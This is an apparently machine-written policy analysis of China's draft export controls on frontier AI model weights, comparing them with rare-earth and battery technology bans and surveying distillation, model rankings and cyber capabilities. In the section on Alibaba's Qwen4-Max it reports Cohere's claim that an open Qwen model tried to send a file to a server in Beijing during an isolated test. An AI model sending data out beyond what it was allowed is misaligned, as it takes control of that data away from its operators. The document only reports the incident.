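| API access | The service ends at once, and the customer has nothing in reserve | Usually a matter of changing and retesting software |
| Downloaded weights | The model keeps working, but the customer gets no newer version | Usually a matter of installing and retesting another model |
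| A separation process | The plant keeps running, but may lack parts and repairs | Hard |

API customers are the easiest to cut off, but they are also among the quickest to find another supplier. Magnet buyers have fewer alternatives, although they can keep producing for longer after a cutoff. Magnets therefore give a government more leverage, because the threat to withhold them lasts as long as the buyer has no other source. API access protects the technology itself better, because the owner can monitor how customers use the model and never hands it over.

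Serving foreign users through an API also ties up Chinese AI companies' chips, a constraint that magnet makers don't face when they export. Webster notes that limited access to semiconductors makes it hard for Chinese start-ups to serve users while training their next models. When a developer publishes its weights, foreign companies run the model on their own hardware. A ban on open releases would push foreign demand back onto Chinese servers that are already short of capacity.

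Developers would lose other benefits. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide use of open Chinese models leads to improvements, which attract more users. Webster adds that open releases help start-ups attract investors and staff and may bring business to Chinese cloud companies. A cathode maker gets little of this when a foreign rival adopts its recipe. Restricting weights is therefore less commercially attractive than restricting a process, even with the API exception.

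### How long does an advantage last?

China has banned the export of technology for separating rare earths since at least 2008 and still refines about 90% of the world's supply. Battery materials change faster, but Chinese companies were still the only ones with fourth-generation LFP powder 15 months after one of them announced it.

Leads in AI are usually shorter than leads in factory know-how. For each major open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days between its release and the earlier date when a public closed model first matched its score. This gap was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 days for Kimi K3, and 64 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot published on 4 November 2026. By 3 December, the gap had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared.

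Other measures give longer gaps:

- Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its index of general ability.
- Mozilla estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete.
- *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 tests, found four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance.

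The private tests may be the better guide, because a developer can train a model to do well on public questions. All these figures leave out unreleased models. They mostly measure how quickly Chinese developers match American ones, which is only indirect evidence of how long a Chinese lead would last. Raschka found that the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Foreign users who lost access to new Chinese weights could therefore fall back on a model roughly three months behind.

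AI also gets cheaper quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five tests fell about 13-fold a year, 18 times as fast as the price of lithium batteries. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. The cost falls fastest, by about 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches the score.

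The ordinary licensing procedure can take 45 working days, or about nine weeks, which is almost exactly as long as the 64-day gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro. At the steepest rate that Roodman and Bye found, the cost of matching a new model's performance would fall by just over half while officials reviewed the application. A Chinese AI developer could lose the sale because of a nine-week delay that would barely matter to a company planning a refinery.

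Short leads reduce the benefit of a restriction without removing it. Beijing could hold back each new model for a few months and keep foreigners permanently that far behind. The value of this delay depends partly on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a Rhodium Group research note from December 2026, says the fundamental question is whether fully automating this work would give the front-runner a decisive lead or take effect gradually. If the lead would be decisive, a few months could matter more than a decade's advantage in magnets. The argument mainly concerns the American lead at present, but it would apply equally to a Chinese one.

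### Imitation through outputs and papers

Withholding weights doesn't stop competitors from learning from a model. In distillation, a developer prompts one model and uses its answers as training data for another, as Toner (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate. The developer needs only API access to do this. A buyer can learn much less from a magnet, because analysing its composition doesn't directly show the furnace settings used to make it.

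The best-documented cases of distillation involve Chinese companies and American models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax alone accounted for over 13 million of them, according to Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) names six Chinese companies and concludes that distillation significantly shortened their development times and reduced their costs.

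Chinese commentators reject the accusation. Tian Feng, a former head of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, says distillation is a common industry technique and the complaints are an attempt to hold China back (Chen and Zhang, 2026, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*). Anthropic agrees that the technique is common and often legitimate. The dispute is more about permission and scale than about whether imitation works.

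Distillation copies some skills better than others. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) argues that a distilled model can approach the original's test scores without learning to recover from its own errors. A developer can teach that skill through reinforcement learning, which includes practice on the model's own mistakes. Under the draft's ranking test, an imitation could therefore need a licence because it ranks in the world's top ten on public evaluations, even if it is less useful in practice than its rank suggests.

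Western developers learn from Chinese models too. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American company Thinking Machines did the initial training of its Inkling model independently, then used data from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning, in which a model learns from example answers. If Moonshot had offered Kimi K2.5 only through an API, it could have forbidden this in its terms of use and tried to detect and block large-scale data collection. Withholding weights would therefore make imitation slower and more expensive, but the American companies' experience suggests that imitation would continue.

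Research papers also spread know-how. Webster traces today's language models to a 2017 Google paper that developers everywhere could read and build on. Industrial companies publish their methods too, in patents, but a patent gives its owner the right to stop others from using them. The draft exempts technology already in the public domain, so it could not undo what Chinese developers have published and could only discourage them from publishing more.

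### Substitutes abroad and chips from abroad

When China tightened its rare-earth controls in October 2025, Chatham House's *China’s new restrictions on rare earth exports send a stark warning* (2025) urged Western countries to build resilience. For heavy rare earths, that meant building refining capacity almost from scratch. Buyers of advanced AI, by contrast, already have alternatives. In a 1 September 2026 ranking by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, reproduced by Mozilla, the top four models were closed and the next four were open.

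A Chinese restriction would mainly affect customers who want a cheap model they can run and modify themselves. BOFIT's *Weekly Review 34/2026* (2026), a Bank of Finland publication, reports that four of the five best open-weight models were Chinese in August 2026 and that European companies such as Siemens were experimenting with Chinese models. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that prominent American developers were also building products on them. These users would have had few good replacements that summer, but Amazon's release of Ergo on 1 December gave them a better one.

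Foreign customers cannot fully rely on American models, since Washington barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's in June 2026. That gives a European or Indian company a reason to want weights on its own computers, so Chinese open models have value beyond their rankings. But if Beijing withheld them, most foreign customers would have to pay more or accept an older model. Few would have to stop work, as a factory might without magnets. A restriction would also spare American companies low-priced competition, so Washington might not offer much to have it lifted.

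China also has less control over the inputs to AI. It could carry out every step from rare-earth ore to finished magnet at home, but its AI developers depend heavily on foreign chips. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to shocks in semiconductor supply. The chip shortage already affects individual companies. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

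Some Chinese developers have made up the shortfall by renting American chips in data centres outside China. In November 2026, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement, together with an end to some chip sales, would raise the American advantage in computing power from six times to 12 times in 2027. By 2030 the advantage could be five to 17 times, depending on how many chips China makes itself.

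This dependence makes a restriction on weights riskier, because Washington could respond by tightening chip supplies. Beijing could in turn restrict rare earths, and Rhodium Group expects fear of Chinese retaliation to keep the United States from fully enforcing its controls. But China's leverage would then come from the metals and magnets, and the weights would add little to it.

### Which parts of the precedent carry over?

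The clearest parallel is with lithium iron phosphate (LFP) batteries, where China restricts exports of the best methods for making cathode powder but not of the powder itself. With model weights, officials have even more reason to decide whether to allow a transfer before it happens, because they can't recall a file once it's sent.

The rare-earth technology ban is a poor guide to how long a restriction on weights would stay effective. That ban had years to work because foreign companies had to master a difficult process and few people outside China could teach them. A restricted model would probably face a foreign equal within months, and many customers could switch sooner. Withholding weights also wouldn't give China the power it gained from withholding rare-earth goods, as long as American companies sell models at least as good.

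In AI, the closest equivalent to separation know-how is the ability to train the next model, which lies in engineers' expertise and in unpublished data and methods. This ability takes a long time to acquire, and downloading a model's weights doesn't transfer it. The rare-earth precedent therefore supports Beijing's travel limits on AI staff and its order against the sale of Manus better than it supports a control on open weights.

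## What does the record predict for future frontier weights?

Based on the earlier cases, Beijing will probably let Chinese developers keep publishing frontier weights for now, while retaining a legal means of stopping a particular release. The cases are less useful for predicting when officials might use that power. When the ministries published the AI draft, the best Chinese models were still some months behind the best American ones, so the claim that Beijing restricts a technology once China leads in it doesn't fit the draft well.

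### How far behind were the Chinese models?

Estimates of the gap range from about two to eight months, depending on the test, the model and the date. CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models, produced the longest estimate, from tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. The table shows it alongside later estimates.

| Source | Chinese model | Ability tested | Months or days behind |
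|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| Raschka, at release in July | Kimi K3 | General | 95 days |
| EconoTimes, citing CAISI | GLM-5.3 | Combined benchmarks | About 4 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, 4 November | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 64 days |
| Raschka, 3 December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 93 days |

None of these figures is for 16 October, the day of the draft, but Raschka's dates allow an estimate. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 27 July. If no other Chinese model had overtaken it by 16 October, 81 days later, the gap had grown to 176 days, or almost six months. Moonshot launched the stronger Kimi K3.1 Pro a week after the draft. That model matched Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released 52 days earlier.

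On 3 December, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index Raschka uses with 368 points, and Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337. Raschka adds that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so the real gap in time could be longer or shorter.

Chinese models sometimes come first on a single test. In November, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max scored 75.7 on the coding test DeepSWE, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5 to Opus 5.5's 59.6. Qwen4-Max ranked first on four of the 16 tests in Alibaba's launch post, according to a count by a Korean developers' forum in *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026).

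China does lead in a narrower field, models that anyone can download, and a defender of the claim could cite this. Kimi K3.1 Pro is about three months ahead of the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, which scored 323. The lead was probably larger on 16 October, when Amazon had not yet released Ergo. But the draft offers an automatic licence for open release, so if Beijing meant to protect this lead, it chose the mildest control.

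Peng Xianke and other Chinese researchers proposed a selection procedure in March 2026 that would also have made the entry hard to justify. It requires that China lead the world in the technology and that buyers can't easily go elsewhere. Frontier weights fail the first test on general ability and, for most customers, the second.

The strict version of the claim therefore has a provisional counterexample. The ministries could still drop the entry, as they dropped solar wafers in 2023. And if officials grant every automatic licence, the entry would hardly restrict open releases.

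### Applying the four explanations

China could have imposed the older controls to protect a lead, gain leverage over foreign governments, prevent dangerous uses, or keep industry at home. These four motives fit the AI draft to different degrees, and each gives a different reason to expect tighter rules later.

| Motive | Fit with the draft | What would prompt a tighter rule |
|---|---|---|
| Protecting a lead | Poor on timing; better on thresholds, which cover only the top models | Chinese models overtaking American ones |
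| Leverage | Poor so far: no country named, and relations were improving | A new American measure, or a breakdown in trade talks |
| Preventing dangerous uses | Good for hacking tools, poor for open releases | An attack, or alarming test results |
| Keeping industry at home | Good: full review for private deals, registration for foreign takeovers | More companies moving abroad |

AsiaOne framed the draft as part of China's competition with Washington, and American policy has since provided a small test of the leverage explanation. In November 2026, days before President Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on Chinese access to computing power. The new rule limited the rental of American chips abroad and made it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories. Rhodium Group calls it the department's biggest move on technology controls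 in Trump's second term.

If Beijing regarded weights as a bargaining tool, this was an obvious moment to hold some back. By early December there was no public sign that it had. Only a few weeks had passed, however, and officials may have been waiting for the outcome of the trade talks. Beijing could also restrict rare earth exports, which hurt American buyers more than withholding weights would.

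The record best fits the explanation that China restricts exports to keep industry at home, if "industry" means companies and engineers more than factory jobs. This explanation accounts for the order against Meta's purchase of Manus, the travel limits on AI staff and the draft's stricter treatment of private sales. If it is right, officials have little reason to block an open release, because the developer and its engineers stay in China.

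### Was Beijing preparing the law in advance?

Another reply is that China was behind in October 2026, but the draft was preparation for a time when it might lead. Writing a rule, consulting companies and setting up a licensing procedure can take a year, while a three-month gap could close with one good model. If the government waited until China led, the weights might already be public. The ranking test suits this purpose well because it would cover the strongest Chinese models whether they ranked ninth in the world or first.

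Rare earths are a precedent, since Beijing began its legal preparations years before the sweeping controls of October 2025. But China already dominated rare-earth refining throughout those years. None of the main industrial cases shows the ministries controlling a technology before Chinese companies were strong in it.

MOFCOM's existing power to restrict an unlisted technology temporarily also weakens this reply, because the ministry doesn't need a new entry to act in an emergency. The entry would add a routine process, with a standing duty to apply, advance notice of each release, and officials who know the companies and their models. Refusing an application would then be easier and less conspicuous than imposing an emergency ban.

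The preparation argument can explain almost anything, because it can account for a control whether it comes before or after China takes the lead. To be testable, the argument has to predict that officials will approve nearly every open release while Chinese models trail and start refusing some soon after a Chinese model takes first place. If officials still approve nearly every release well after that, the argument will look wrong.

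### The case for tighter control

Catherine Thorbecke's Straits Times column *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) argues that Beijing is showing it can stop the flow of open models, though it is not doing so now. She writes that foreign start-ups and research institutions have come to depend on Chinese models as an alternative to Silicon Valley. The more they depend on these models, the more a threat to withhold the next one would matter.

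The record gives some reason to expect a light control to tighten. In 2025, China's rare-earth controls expanded in six months from seven metals to nearly the whole industry. Its proposed solar controls went from licences for wafer technology in 2022 to a mix of licences and bans in 2026. Officials could tighten the AI rule without amending it, by taking longer to issue "automatic" licences or deciding that fewer releases qualify.

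Even if officials did nothing, the fixed size threshold would cover more models as developers build larger ones. It looks like a limit for exceptional models in 2026, but may apply to every serious Chinese flagship in 2028. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes that model as "3T-class" (about 3 trillion parameters), and Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion.

Li (2026) reached a similar view in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, published in July, before the draft. Li saw the planned AI dialogue between Washington and Beijing more as a change in the rivalry than as an easing of tensions, with both governments tightening control over frontier AI.

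But controls have also loosened. In 2023 the ministries relaxed some of the rare-earth entries and narrowed the AI entries on speech, so a 2020 prediction that the speech entries would only get stricter would have been wrong within about three years.

### The case for lasting openness

Several Chinese commentators expect the new rules to help open models spread. According to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026), Yuyuan Tantian argued that the Catalogue was meant to draw boundaries, and noted that MOFCOM had explained what it would leave alone in more detail than what it would control. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian also said foreign users wanted other Chinese open-source developers to follow DeepSeek and MiniMax.

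An unnamed brokerage analyst and an unnamed start-up founder gave a commercial version of the argument in 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026). Both expect clearer rules to bring in more business. The analyst said many foreign customers had held back because they were unsure of the legal risk, and that a working registration process would increase their trust. The founder said small companies had been cautious abroad because they had to judge for themselves what the law allowed.

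Openness serves the Chinese state as well as the companies. Webster points out that American companies keep even their older models closed, while China appears to share its best. Cheap, capable open models also put pressure on American companies' high prices, which may please Chinese leaders who resent Washington's chip controls. Beijing would give up that pressure if it held the weights back.

The new American computing rule could give Chinese companies more reason to let foreign customers run their models themselves. Rhodium Group estimates that under lenient American policy, the American advantage in computing power would peak at seven times in 2027 and fall to three to five times by 2030. Strict enforcement would leave Chinese companies with even fewer chips for serving those customers. Scarcity could also have the opposite effect, since a company that spends most of its computing power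 on one model has more reason to charge for it.

Some of these forecasts come from sources with a stake in them. Yuyuan Tantian has links to the state broadcaster, and the founder sells AI abroad. The argument also depends on the assumption that what benefits Chinese AI as a whole will benefit each developer. A company that pays for training may prefer to sell access to its model rather than release the weights, so openness could decline without any instruction from Beijing.

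### The case that Beijing has not decided

Webster argued in August that the government had not settled how to balance openness and control. Xi's speech at the Shanghai conference made four points, Webster notes. The first included a call to encourage open source, which many observers had taken as a firm commitment, and the second called for greater awareness of risk and for AI that is secure and controllable. The speech ended with a call for better safeguards against loss of control. Webster cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks "control" here refers to more than an AI system escaping its operators, though the term would include that danger.

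On this view, a change in perceived risk would decide whether China restricts future frontier weights. Webster doubts that the risk would be political dissent. Chinese internet users must verify their identity at several points, the authorities closely monitor online platforms, and the most capable models need expensive hardware. Someone who used an open model to organise a protest would still have to reach the public through monitored channels.

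Cyberattacks on China are a more likely trigger. In July, Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall on cyberattack tests by the British and American governments, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Webster sees this weakness as one reason officials had tolerated open releases.

The weakness has since become less reassuring. EconoTimes reports an Anthropic test in which Z.ai's GLM-5.3 completed a full software exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, while Claude Mythos Preview did so in 56. The six-attempt difference is too small to show which model is better. In a separate test of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took complete control of a program's execution in 4% of trials and Mythos Preview in 6%. Z.ai said GLM-5.3's cyber abilities had advanced faster than the company expected late in training.

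Moonshot's newest model is further evidence of this. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but its predecessor had scored only 33%.

Cryptography may soon give officials a more serious reason to worry. In early December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. If an American company released a model with this ability in early 2027 and the open-weight gap stayed at about three months, an open Chinese model could match it by the middle of the year. Barry estimates a longer gap for cyber skills, so a match there might take until autumn.

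So far, Beijing's behaviour is consistent with Webster's account. Officials proposed a licence instead of a ban after GLM-5.3 was already public, and Moonshot released a more capable model less than three weeks later. But the forecast that everything depends on perceived risk is hard to refute, because Webster identifies the kind of danger that matters most without saying how much of it would lead Beijing to act.

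### What developers have done since the draft

Two decisions by large developers have attracted the most attention since 16 October. Moonshot published its best model, and Alibaba kept its new flagship closed.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 October | DeepSeek publishes DeepInfer, its internal software for running models |
| 22 October | Yuyuan Tantian reports the first registrations, by DeepSeek and MiniMax |
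| 23 October | Moonshot launches Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 4 November | Moonshot publishes the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| 16 November | Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without publishing its weights |

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August and published the weights about two weeks later, both before the draft, so the release is evidence only of what Beijing tolerated before then. Some coverage has also mistakenly treated it as having followed the draft.

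Kimi K3.1 Pro is the better test. Its size alone would put it in the restricted class, yet TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirms that anyone can download it from Hugging Face. Moonshot published the weights 12 days after launching the model, compared with 10 days for Kimi K3 in July. If the company registered first, the process added little or no delay. There appears to be no public record of a registration, so Moonshot may instead have decided that the interim duty did not cover a free download.

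MiniMax's registration shows how officials could learn of a model before the public does. According to 财联社, it covered models the company had recently released and others it had yet to release. If other companies also register models before release, MOFCOM will have time to raise objections in private, even before the licence requirement takes effect.

Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed looks more like a step back from openness, but it also returns the company to its earlier practice after a single exception. The Korean forum reports that Qwen3.8-Max, released in August, was the first model in the Max series with public weights. Alibaba also plans to publish the small and medium-sized Qwen4 models, according to 钛媒体's *阿里正式发布Qwen4*.

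### A company's choice or a state order?

Alibaba had good commercial reasons to withhold Qwen4-Max's weights. It sells the model through its own cloud service at $1.50 per million input tokens and $4.50 per million output tokens. If the weights were public, competing cloud companies could sell the same model without paying to train it. On one of Alibaba's internal tests, the average cost per task fell from $4.43 with the previous model to $1.67, which makes the service more attractive to sell.

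Concerns about safety or reputation may also have contributed. Alibaba removed training data that would have improved the model's attack skills. In October, the Canadian AI company Cohere said that an open Qwen model had tried to send a file to a server in Beijing during an isolated test. A company under such scrutiny might prefer to keep a new flagship model where it can monitor and correct it.

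There is no direct evidence of a government order. Moonshot had published a larger model 12 days earlier, so Beijing was evidently not stopping all releases of this size. Alibaba's announcement came one day after the public comment period closed, but a preview had opened on 11 November, and nothing else connects the announcement to the comment period. A commercial decision is more likely, though officials could have advised Alibaba privately, as they did with solar manufacturers.

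Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 is a clearer example of company choice. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company held back the weights for two weeks while approved security partners tested the model, then published them. An outsider who knew only about the delay could have wrongly attributed it to a government review.

Several kinds of evidence would help tell the two apart in future:

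- **Private sales abroad.** A company that withholds weights for profit should still be willing to install the model on a foreign bank's servers for a high enough price. If it refuses every such customer but serves similar ones in China, an export restriction is more likely.
- **Broken promises.** A developer that never promised weights has probably made a business decision. One that announced a release date and then cancelled it without explanation may have received an instruction.
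- **Timing across companies.** Commercial choices should vary from one developer to another. If Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai all stopped within a few weeks, a common instruction would be the simplest explanation.
- **Model sizes.** A cluster of new models just below 2 trillion parameters would suggest that developers were avoiding the licence, even if officials had refused none.
- **Company filings.** MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange about its registration, so it would probably also have to disclose a refusal that hurt its business.

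It may soon be harder to tell whether a lab has closed its models for commercial reasons or because of the licence requirement. Stan mentions reports that DeepSeek raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Investors who put in that much will expect revenue, and DeepSeek could respond by closing its best models just as the requirement takes effect.

### When might the rules take effect?

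Two earlier drafts provide a rough timetable. The ministries published the first on 30 December 2022 and its final text on 21 December 2023, 356 days later. They published the second on 2 January 2025 and its final text on 15 July, 194 days later. Counted from 16 October 2026, the same intervals would put a final text on 28 April or 7 October 2027.

Two cases provide very little evidence for a forecast. If the three waiting times are equally likely to fall in any order of length, the new one has a one-in-three chance of being shorter than both earlier ones, a one-in-three chance of falling between them, and a one-in-three chance of being longer than both. April to October is therefore a reasonable centre for a forecast, but the final text is more likely to appear outside that period than within it.

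The wait may be longer this time because the new draft proposes 40 additions, compared with seven in the 2022 draft and one in the January 2025 draft, and the ministries still have to write a procedure for automatic licences. But companies already have to register exports under a temporary rule, which officials may want to replace quickly. AI also changes fast enough to make thresholds from 2026 look dated by the end of 2027.

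Both earlier drafts changed before they took effect, so the final AI entries may well differ from the proposal, especially in the vague ranking test.

More frontier models will probably come out before then. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 98 days apart. At that pace it would launch one more flagship by 28 April 2027, or three by 7 October. If it publishes their weights, the later licence requirement will not affect those copies. These dates apply only to the Catalogue, but MOFCOM could use its temporary power to restrict a model at any time.

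### Signs of three possible outcomes

Officials could approve open releases automatically, refuse some of them, or ban the export of the strongest models. The time between a model's launch and the release of its weights is the easiest sign to measure. For Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was ten days to about two weeks.

| Sign | Automatic approval | Selective refusal | Ban on the top tier |
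|---|---|---|---|
| Time from launch to public weights | Stays at about two weeks | Rises to months for some models | Weights never appear |
| Who publishes large models | Small developers as well as famous ones | Some developers, while others with similar models wait | Nobody above the thresholds |
| Final Catalogue entry | Restricted, with a deadline for granting automatic licences | Restricted, with no deadline or with vague conditions | Prohibited, with a code ending in J |
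| Changes to models | Developers choose their own safeguards | Officials require changes before release | Only smaller or weaker versions come out |
| Private installations abroad | Ordinary licences arrive on time | Approval depends on the buyer or country | Companies stop offering them |

Selective refusal would be the hardest to detect, because a developer might abandon a release after a private conversation without ever applying for permission. A ban would be easier to recognise, either from a published rule or from several companies that had released weights regularly all stopping at once. One closed flagship model, such as Qwen4-Max, is consistent with all three outcomes.
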